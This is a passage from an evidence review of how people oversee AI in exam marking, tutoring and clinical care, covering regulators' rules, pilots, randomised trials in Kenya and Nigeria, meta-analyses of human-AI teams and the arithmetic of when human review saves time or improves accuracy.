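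The AI's scores were comparable to the assessors' and tended to fall within the range of human scores. The researchers conclude that a national system is viable if assessors keep responsibility for the final mark, which they believe EU law also requires. They compared AI scores with human scores, so their evidence concerns the quality of the AI's draft marks, and assessors who see those drafts may mark differently from those who don't. Some students also didn't take the trial seriously and wrote only a few words. Anyone can agree that such essays deserve zero, so including them may inflate the agreement between AI and humans.

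The study also covers human marking. In the real year 12 exam, two experts mark each essay without seeing the other's score, and a third steps in if they differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third marker. Ninety-six students appealed, and 60% of them got a higher score. This shows that two trained people can still give an essay the wrong mark, though not that most marks were too low, because students with good grounds are the most likely to appeal. Supporters of approval can answer that the appeals succeeded because there was someone to reconsider the essay.

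In September 2023, Ofqual told exam boards and other awarding organisations in England that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations. In a policy paper, Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking. It also takes a precautionary view, because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how the AI reached a mark could make results unfair. Employers and universities rely on the about 11 million certificates that the system issues each year. Ofqual updated the paper in July 2026 and said its approach "remains the same", in a notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

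The first reason is partly a matter of definition. Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. A better AI still wouldn't be a person, so it couldn't qualify as an assessor until Ofqual changed the definition. The precautionary reason could weaken as the technology improves. In January 2026, Ofqual (2026) described AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. But the working paper it published at the same time, Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), examines principles and doesn't test how well particular systems mark. Williamson finds no general case yet for the validity of AI marking in these exams and asks for separate evidence for each qualification, but she accepts principled arguments for AI marking under the right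 conditions.

The rule forbids AI from being the only marker, but it doesn't require a person to approve every mark. Williamson suggests that if AI ever became the main marker, people could second-mark every answer, second-mark some of them, or monitor the statistics. Only the first option would have a person look at every student's work. She leaves open how much human involvement accountability needs, calling it "a key regulatory question".

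Williamson also writes that AI may not be the "primary" marker, but in the human-in-the-loop model it's hard to say who that is when the AI proposes 12 out of 20 and the teacher agrees. The problem has already come up in coursework, which teachers mark themselves. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the large exam boards, told schools to make sure that teachers don't rely solely on AI for marking (JCQ, 2025). In November 2026, its guidance that teachers may use chatbots to help mark coursework drew an angry response. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reports that Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's in London, objected that teachers had no training for this, that they could use any chatbot they liked, and that nobody had shown that general chatbots mark fairly. JCQ replied that AI must never be the sole or primary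 means of marking and that expert human oversight must remain. That safeguard depends on the quality of the oversight, and a school can't easily tell whether a teacher who agreed with the chatbot had judged the work first.

### What happened when lecturers tried it

Jisc, which provides digital services to UK colleges and universities, ran into this difficulty in a year-long pilot that began in 2025. The pilot tested whether AI could reduce the work of marking in a way that staff and students would accept. Some participants used products made for education (Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic), while others set up their own assistants in ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Jisc imposed few rules, but it required human oversight wherever AI marked or commented on students' work. It gathered participants' experiences through group sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations.

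Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* describes two problems. The first is steering, in which the AI's feedback looks like a complete evaluation and a teacher who reads it may be influenced by it instead of reviewing it critically. If the AI has praised an essay's structure, even a careful teacher can start from the idea that the structure is good.

The second problem is that teachers can end up only glancing at the essay and the feedback before clicking "next". Jisc first took this for a lack of diligence, but then saw the reasoning behind it. The teachers were using AI to save time, so they expected to trust it with some of the work. If they had to examine every essay and comment closely, they could reasonably question the point of using it.

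The most promising approach in the pilot was dual marking. The teacher reads the student's work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback, so they have already formed their own view when they review the AI's first draft. The teacher then gives the AI their notes on the essay and their criticisms of the draft, and the AI writes a second draft. The teacher concentrates on how well the work succeeds as a whole and what stands out in it, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes up the detail. TeacherMatic supports this process, and teachers can build assistants in general chatbots to do the same.

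Dual marking lies between the human-in-the-loop and co-pilot models, since the teacher forms a view first but the AI still writes a full evaluation for approval. Writing that view down addresses the AI's influence on the teacher's judgement more directly than a warning to be careful, because the teacher can compare it with the AI's opinion. It also makes it harder to skip reading the essay, although a teacher in a hurry could still write two vague lines and move on.

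Graide compares a new piece of work with earlier ones and recommends comments based on what the same teacher wrote before. It doesn't use a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. The teacher checks whether each comment fits, which Jisc compares to a master checking an apprentice's work. Teachers can review these comments more easily because they recognise their own judgements, but if a teacher has always been too harsh about punctuation, Graide will recommend comments that are too harsh as well.

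Jisc's evidence comes from participants' reports. It includes no timings, so it can't show that dual marking saves work, and it doesn't measure how much the notes reduce steering.

### When approval saves time

Whether approval saves work is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *t* be the time to do a task unaided, *r* the time to review the AI's version, *p* the share of outputs that need repair, and *f* the time each repair takes. Approval saves time only if

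*r* + *p* × *f* < *t*

Suppose a teacher takes 12 minutes to mark an essay unaided. Reviewing the AI's marking takes 4 minutes, and 30% of essays take another 6 minutes to correct. The average is 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.8 minutes, less than half the original time. For 120 essays, the total falls from 24 hours to 11.6.

On these figures, the teacher would save time however badly the AI marked, because the average would be only 10 minutes even if every essay needed repair. The saving comes almost entirely from the review taking only four minutes. In practice, *p* is the share of essays that the teacher repairs, which is smaller than the share that need repair if the teacher misses some errors. A teacher who clicks "approve" after ten seconds and repairs nothing will therefore record the largest saving.

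Now suppose 8 of the original 12 minutes went on reading and judging the essay, and 4 on writing comments. A four-minute review is too short for the reading and judging. Proper review takes those 8 minutes, plus perhaps 2 more to compare the essay with the AI's draft. Repairs take less time, because a teacher who has already read the essay can write fresh comments in at most 4 minutes. The average is then 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 11.2 minutes. The teacher saves 48 seconds an essay, or 1.6 hours over the whole pile instead of 12.4. If more than half the drafts needed repair, approval would take longer than marking unaided. Williamson sees the same difficulty in national exams, where it is hard to add human review without losing the gain in efficiency.

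Dual marking would save more time if the teacher's notes led to better drafts. If repairs fell to 10%, the average would be 10.4 minutes. That is still a modest saving, and a college might do better to justify the system by its feedback. The Estonian exam, for example, gives students little more than a single number, and AI could add a detailed breakdown that assessors have no time to write.

Approval saves more time when checking is much quicker than doing the work, as with a short tutoring message. After their trial, Eedi and Google tried to measure this in an informal simulation, with six tutors working and six others playing students. Supervised chats took longer, at 5.1 minutes against 3.9, but tutors could handle 3.5 of them at once instead of 2.3. The team estimates that a tutor could complete about 41 chats an hour with LearnLM and 35 without, which would save about 14 seconds of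 tutor time per chat and cut the cost from £1.00 to £0.86. The saving depends on tutors dividing their attention among more students, so a school that wanted it would also have to check that tutors were still reading each draft.

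## The case for AI as an adviser to a working professional

Supporters of the co-pilot model would leave the work with the professional and have the AI advise along the way. A tutor who writes every message, for example, has to read what the student said first, and supporters think this promotes good judgement more than any instruction to check carefully.

Supporters of using AI as an adviser expect the professional to stay alert, because nothing happens until that person acts. The professional also keeps full authority, since there is no AI decision to overturn, and keeps practising a skill that someone reviewing AI decisions might lose. The AI adds a second opinion for people who usually have nobody to ask whether they have missed something, such as a teacher marking alone on a Sunday evening or a health worker in a clinic without a doctor.

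Using AI as an adviser takes extra time, because the professional still does the whole job and also has to read the advice. Supporters can rarely justify this use of AI as a way to save labour, so they have to show that the advice improves the work.

### Answers, criticism and evidence

How much the professional decides depends on the kind of advice. When a teacher scores the First World War essay for evidence, an answer-giving adviser suggests two out of five while the teacher is still reading. A critic waits until the teacher has given four, then objects that the essay doesn't say where the letter came from. The teacher remembers the lesson and keeps the four. An evaluative adviser lists the passages that support a high score and the gaps that count against one, without recommending a score, and the teacher weighs them.

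An AI that gives answers is closest to the human-in-the-loop model, because the teacher may see its score before forming a view. An AI critic responds after the teacher's first judgement and so cannot influence it, but it can work only from what the teacher has written down.

The term "evaluative AI" comes from Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), a response to systems that recommend an answer and then defend it with an explanation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that such systems may push people to accept the recommendation without question or reject it outright. Under Miller's alternative, a doctor who suspects pneumonia would ask the AI for the evidence for and against that diagnosis, and could then ask how it compares with the evidence for bronchitis. The AI may still rule out unlikely options or propose new ones, so it keeps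 some influence over the result.

The experimental evidence for this design is mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments comparing the design with ordinary recommendations and with explanations alone. People who saw evidence for and against made more accurate decisions than those who got recommendations and relied less on wrong advice, though they also rejected slightly more good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) added a group with no AI and a group that got both recommendations and evidence. It found no significant improvement in decisions, and participants engaged little with the evidence.

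In the first set of experiments, participants who saw the evidence concentrated on it more than on their own background knowledge. This should worry teachers, because a list of passages from the essay would not remind a teacher that the class had read the letter.

### Plain chatbots for doctors

The simplest AI adviser is a chatbot that a professional can consult at will. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 25 US doctors ChatGPT, running GPT-4, alongside their usual reference sources, while another 25 had only the usual sources (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases adapted from real patients. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used the AI scored the proposed diagnoses, the reasons for and against each one, and the next steps.

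The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined its instructions, while the doctors had no training in using it and many had seldom used a chatbot. Although GPT-4's own score also rests on only six cases, run three times, these doctors still gained almost nothing from access to a strong adviser.

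In a second trial, published in 2025, Goh and colleagues gave doctors information about each patient in stages. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) report in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* that this time GPT-4 brought a modest improvement, and that later gains may depend on training doctors to use AI or on a structured way of working with it.

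Their own study tested a system that gives answers without being asked. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an AI followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors' final list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with the AI and 62% without it. The comparison favours the AI, because doctors working without it could not look anything up. The authors list Medsys AI, the company that makes the system, among their affiliations.

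The AI helped mainly with the hardest cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about eight percentage points worse with it. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it ranked that diagnosis first 56% of the time, compared with 39% when it was hidden. That difference may be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if some doctors were adopting the AI's mistakes.

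### AI Consult in Kenya

The most complete evidence on AI as a critic of professionals' work comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients there. In 2024 Penda gave them an AI that commented on a visit when they pressed a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

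Penda rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, to run automatically. When a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines. The answer comes back in about three seconds as one of three colours. Green shows a tick, yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged after acknowledging a red alert.

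Penda had to work out when to run the check. It first tried running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to these clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. The reported figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the AI and 35% without it, and treatment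 errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

The software had much less effect before Penda began to promote it. In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the AI's alerts left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits. The rate was about the same among clinicians for whom the AI ran silently, without showing its alerts. Penda then made the tool more reliable, appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

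Clinicians with the AI also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the tool. They may have been learning partly medicine and partly what the software checks for in the record.

There are other reasons for caution. The panel judged written records, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so better record-keeping could explain part of the improvement. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 without. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes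 GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed with a randomised trial, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

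Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure with the AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. At Kawangware, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with the AI and only 24 saw one without it.

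The records did improve. An expert panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 of them. For the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the AI. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified. Clinicians often followed only part of a good suggestion. At least 289 of the 573 partial responses must have been unjustified, because refusals and cases of full compliance total only 427, fewer than the 716 responses the panel judged unjustified.

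### Why better plans may not change outcomes

Most people who visit a primary care clinic will be no worse two weeks later whatever the clinician does, and a few will get worse despite excellent care. A clinician's error changes the outcome only for the remaining patients.

Suppose that treatment fails for 2% of patients, that a quarter of those failures come from clinicians' errors, and that an AI prevents 15% of the errors. The failure rate then falls by

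0.02 × 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.00075

or less than one patient in 1,000. A trial would need more than a million patients to have a good chance of detecting a change that small. Agweyu and colleagues designed theirs to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. For modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths, they estimate that a trial would need over 100,000 patients.

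Some benefits would also come too late to show up after 14 days. If a clinician treats high blood pressure they would otherwise have missed, the patient may avoid a stroke ten years later. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, which left less room for improvement, and advice can't help a patient whose clinician ignores it.

For these reasons, a real benefit could have stayed hidden. The better records may also have made the improvement in care look larger than it was, since a reviewer who reads only the notes can't see what the clinician failed to ask or write down.

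### Advice checked by doctors who saw the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed around this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan. An AI commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A doctor independently examined the same patient and provided the treatment, so the AI's advice never affected anyone's care. Afterwards the doctor rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Many patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection.

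The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients, and after 95% of visits they reported that the AI had helped them provide better care. Academic doctors who read the notes of 59 selected patients judged that 63% of the original plans contained an error, and that revision cut that share by 16 percentage points.

The doctors who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of original plans and 63% of revised ones, and saw no clear improvement even for the same 59 patients. The academics had more training and seem to have given more weight to untreated high blood pressure, which the AI often raised. They may have been right to, but the on-site doctors had met the patients and could judge whether more aggressive treatment was likely to work.

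The laboratory test results don't depend on either group's opinion. After the AI's feedback, the health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one of each was positive. They also usefully dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but dropped one that would have been positive. In that case, the AI had advised confirming a positive test before treating, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

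The team then used another AI model, GPT-5, to compare each recommendation with the on-site doctor's own plan.

| If followed, the recommendation would bring the plan | Made per patient | Followed per patient | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the doctor's | 1.98 | 0.74 | 37% |
| Further from the doctor's | 1.32 | 0.44 | 34% |
| Neither, or unclear | 0.45 | 0.09 | 19% |

The health workers rejected about two-thirds of the AI's advice, so they were hardly deferring to it. But they had trouble telling good advice from bad, following 37% of the recommendations that agreed with the doctor and 34% of those that didn't.

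Poor information explains part of this. When the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the doctor's, the AI's advice on laboratory tests improved. The AI still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the doctor's plan.

The Kenyan panel judged 92% of Penda's alerts appropriate, a much better result than the Nigerian one, but the two figures measure different things. The panel reviewed only the most serious alerts and had not examined the patients. The Nigerian figures cover every suggestion and treat one doctor's plan as the right answer. An AI that flags only serious problems is probably easier to use well, because a health worker given four suggestions has to do more sorting.

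AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind today's best models. Better models should give better advice, which would ease the problem in Kano. They would help less at Penda, where the advice was already good but clinicians often didn't act on it.

### Tutor CoPilot

A tutor has less time than a clinician to weigh advice, because a student is waiting for the next message. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports the main trial of an AI adviser for live tutors. The trial took place in spring 2024 with FEV Tutor, a company that taught mathematics by online chat, and a school district in the southern United States. It covered 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 who had all been performing below grade level.

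When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button for help. The software strips out names and sends the recent messages to a language model, with guidance drawn from recordings of experienced teachers explaining how they decide what to say. Three possible replies appear on the tutor's screen, but the student never sees the tool. The tutor can edit one, ask for new versions, pick another teaching strategy from a list, or ignore them all.

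The researchers randomly assigned tutors, rather than students, to work with or without the AI, because the platform matched each student with whichever tutor was free. A student might therefore have a tutor with the AI on Monday and one without it on Wednesday. The researchers measured whether students passed the "exit ticket", a short test they must pass before starting the next lesson.

| Tutors | Passed without the AI | Passed with the AI |
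|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% |

The gains shrank as tutors' ratings and experience rose. When lower-rated tutors used the AI, their students did about as well as students of higher-rated tutors who worked without it. This fits the Spanish simulation, in which the doctors who did worst unaided seemed to gain most. This kind of adviser can bring a novice closer to the standard of a good professional, but it offers less to someone who already meets it.

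The four-point average covers every session in which a tutor had access to the tool, whether or not the tutor used it. In sessions where tutors used it, the estimated gain was 14 points, which suggests that they used it in roughly three sessions out of ten. Tutors with access asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave less generic praise. In interviews, some tutors complained that the suggestions were "too smart" for the grade and needed simplifying.

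The trial doesn't show a lasting effect on students. The team had planned to use end-of-year mathematics scores as its main outcome, but switched to the exit tickets because most students had little contact with tutors who had the AI. The team found no significant gain in the end-of-year scores. It estimates that a full year with the tool might add 0.024 standard deviations, which is very small, though the tool costs only about $20 per tutor per year.

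The study also doesn't settle whether the tutors became more skilled. Their messages improved while the tool was available, but Wang and colleagues leave how much novices retain for later work. Tutors will keep asking better questions without the tool if they have learned to ask them, but not if they have only been picking good replies from a list.

In a later tutoring trial by Eedi and Google, the AI did more of the writing. LearnLM drafted the messages and tutors approved them. Neither this trial nor the earlier one compared AI that advises tutors on request with AI that drafts every message, so a school choosing between them has no direct evidence of which works better.

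### When advice becomes approval

Despite its name, Tutor CoPilot can be a co-pilot for one message and a human-in-the-loop system for the next. If a tutor reads the student's answer, decides to ask a guiding question and borrows the AI's wording, the judgement is the tutor's. If the tutor presses the button before thinking about the mistake and sends the top suggestion, the AI has judged first and the tutor has approved its work, though the chat record would look the same in both cases.

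A single task can also combine both models. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a semester-long experiment at a university with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. A browser extension showed the teaching assistants AI-drafted feedback only after they had finished grading. They therefore decided the grade themselves, but any feedback they took from the draft was the AI's work, used with their approval. If a student asked, a teaching assistant should be able to explain the grade, but might have only skimmed a comment taken from the draft.

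Institutions can pressure professionals to accept an AI critic's objections, even though critics seem safer because the professional has to decide something first. Penda tracked how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved, ranked clinicians against their peers, and praised those who did well. This measure doesn't distinguish a clinician who overlooked an alert from one who read it and had a good reason to disagree. One clinician complained that the software kept flagging injections as wrong even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A clinician who switched to tablets to clear that alert would be following the AI's judgement over their own.

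Penda had strong reasons for the pressure, because most of the alerts were right and ignoring them could be dangerous. During the 2025 study, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the software issued several red alerts recommending oxygen, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. It would be better for a senior clinician to review a sample of the unresolved alerts and count justified refusals in the treating clinician's favour, though this would take more staff time than counting alerts by colour.

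The health workers in Kano rejected advice most of the time, yet accepted bad advice almost as readily as good, so the results also rule out using the rejection rate to test whether a professional is still in charge. A school could learn more by recording a teacher's marks for a sample of essays before and after the AI's comments, then asking a second teacher to choose between the two marks for each essay without knowing which came first. If the second teacher prefers the revised marks no more often than the originals, the first teacher may be in charge but isn't getting much from the advice.

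## Does a human in the decision make it more accurate?

Whether a teacher's review makes an AI's marks more accurate depends on how well the teacher tells right marks from wrong ones and how many marks the AI gets wrong.

### When review lowers the error rate

Let *e* be the AI's error rate and *d* the correction rate, the share of its errors that the reviewer puts right. Let *f* be the spoiling rate, the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. After review, the remaining errors are those the reviewer left in place, *e*(1 − *d*), and those the reviewer introduced, (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is

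*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if the corrections outnumber the new errors:

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

which is the same as

*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

Suppose a teacher corrects 40% of the AI's wrong marks and changes 3% of its right ones to wrong ones. The results for 1,000 essays with a weaker and a better AI are as follows.

| | AI wrong on 10% | AI wrong on 3% |
|---|---|---|
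| Wrong marks before review | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong marks the teacher corrects | 40 | 12 |
| Right marks the teacher spoils | 27 | 29 |
| Wrong marks after review | 87 | 47 |

When a teacher reviews an AI's marking, the error rate falls from 10% to 8.7% with the weaker AI but rises from 3% to 4.7% with the better one. In both cases the teacher corrects 40% of the AI's errors and spoils 3% of its correct marks, but the better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct marks to spoil. Review improves accuracy only if the AI's error rate is above about 7% (0.03 / 0.43).

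This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. The teacher might correct an essay that got 4 and deserved 14, and wrongly lower another from 14 to 13. Review can therefore help even if the teacher adds more errors than they correct. If a correction matters on average *k* times as much as a new error, review is worthwhile when *e* × *d* × *k* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. With the better AI, that happens once *k* passes about 2.4.

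The calculation also assumes that *d* and *f* stay the same as the AI improves. A better AI may make errors that are harder to spot, so *d* could fall. A reviewer who learns to trust the AI will overrule it less, so both rates could fall. If both halve, the break-even point stays at 7%, because it depends only on their ratio, but review does half as much good or harm. To improve on an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

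Reviewers' habits change in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have been rejecting fewer correct findings or catching fewer false ones, and the rejection rate can't distinguish the two. Patient mortality didn't change, but it is too blunt a measure to show which happened. A hospital that measured *d* and *f* when it bought the system would need to measure them again.

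Measuring whether a human makes the decision more accurate requires some way to tell whether the human or the AI was right. Trained markers in Estonia's school-leaving exam sometimes disagree by more than 30%. A school that treated one teacher's mark as correct would count many of the AI's defensible marks as errors and credit the teacher with correcting them.

### Humans and AI together in 106 experiments

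Few studies report correction and spoiling rates. Many more compare the scores of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Researchers call it augmentation when the pair beats the human alone, and synergy when the pair beats either alone. When the AI alone beats the human alone, synergy means that the human corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce, which is the same test as the accuracy condition.

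*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used AI older than today's chatbots. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

To compare such different experiments, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation, whether the task was spotting tumours or writing stories.

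On average, humans working with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain known as augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so there was no synergy on average. An organisation that cared only about the measured score would, on average, have done better to use whichever was stronger alone.

The average combines two opposite results. When the human was better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One research team produced both patterns using the same experimental design, similar participants and an equally accurate AI.

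| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI made 27 errors per 100 cases in both tasks, so the difference must come from the people. In the hotel review task, they introduced four more errors per 100 cases than they corrected. In the bird task, the final error rate was 10%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. People who do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews have no good basis for overruling the AI.

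The type of task mattered too. For decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did 0.27 worse than the better of the two working alone. For creative work such as writing, it did 0.19 better. Only 34 results concerned creative work, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task probably isn't. Scoring an essay is mostly a decision, while writing feedback is mostly creative work, so a teacher may add more by working with the AI on the comments than on the score.

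### The same comparison with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Humans working with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. They still did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52), even though a professional can question generative AI and ask for its reasons.

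The second figure comes from only 171 results from 54 experiments, because the other experiments didn't test the AI alone. More than nine-tenths of the results can therefore be used to test whether AI helped people, but not whether people added anything to the AI. Augmentation was largest where the AI was stronger than the human. Someone could add nothing and still show strong augmentation by copying every answer from a stronger AI.

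Results varied widely between experiments. The *I*² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, was above 90% for both comparisons. The average loss of 0.35 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular school or hospital. Removing eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

Pairs did better by both measures when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is the most useful new finding, because only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided tasks this way. It is tentative, because the researchers compared many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and tasks that are easy to split may differ in other ways from tasks that aren't.

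AI agents did almost all of the update. They followed citations to 15,495 records, read the most promising papers and extracted the numbers. They considered only peer-reviewed papers in English, which excluded preprints, where results on the newest models tend to appear first. They may also have missed eligible papers or misread an experiment's design. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, as did a second agent built on another company's model. The second agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. As with Utah's acne prescriptions, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in almost one paper in ten.

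### Doctors and AI on rare diseases

A recent medical study shows how large the shortfall can be. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns how to combine opinions from several language models. It screens cases for a possible rare disease, then covers diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. The researchers tested it on the written records of 1,287 past patients, 371 of whom had a rare disease, and compared it with 23 doctors from ten hospitals, who worked with and without its help.

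| Rare-disease cases | Doctors alone | Doctors with RareLens | RareLens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised as possibly rare at screening | 36.9% | 56.9% | 78.4% |
| Still correct after the first diagnosis | 7.0% | 32.4% | 52.3% |
| Correct at every stage | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

Doctors with the AI handled about 37 of the 371 rare cases correctly from start to finish, compared with 3 for doctors alone and 79 for the AI alone. Doctors were much more accurate with the AI than without it, but much less accurate than the AI alone. These figures exaggerate both differences, because one mistake at any stage fails the whole case, but the order is the same at screening.

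The doctors had to commit to their own assessment before they saw the AI's. At screening, the AI's advice led them to correct about half of their own errors and change 7% of their right answers to wrong ones, so it clearly helped. These figures measure changes to the doctors' initial answers, while the correction and spoiling rates measure changes to the AI's answers, so a doctor can improve a great deal on their first attempt and still reject much of what the AI got right.

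Chen, Zhou and colleagues didn't measure why the doctors kept so many wrong answers, but they suspect that the doctors distrusted advice that conflicted with their own judgement, or stuck to their first idea. Rare diseases make both more likely, because the correct answer often looks odd. The order of work may also matter. Jisc recommends that teachers form a view before they see the AI's, to protect their independence, but this can also lead teachers to keep their mistakes when the AI is much more accurate than they are.

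People are more likely to have an advantage over an AI when a case is unlike anything in its training data or depends on information it hasn't been given. Supporters of human review often say that people are needed for rare cases, but this study suggests being careful about what "rare" means. A doctor may see a particular disease once in a career, while an AI's training data includes many descriptions of it.

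### The argument that doctors make AI worse

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predicted in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, that AI working alone could be ready for some clinical work, and perhaps much of it, by 2030. They wrote that keeping a human in or on the loop to correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

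The first step in their argument is the claim that AI already outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. For example, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while a group of internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. In simulated consultations, doctors acting as judges rated Google's AMIE well above human doctors at taking a medical history.

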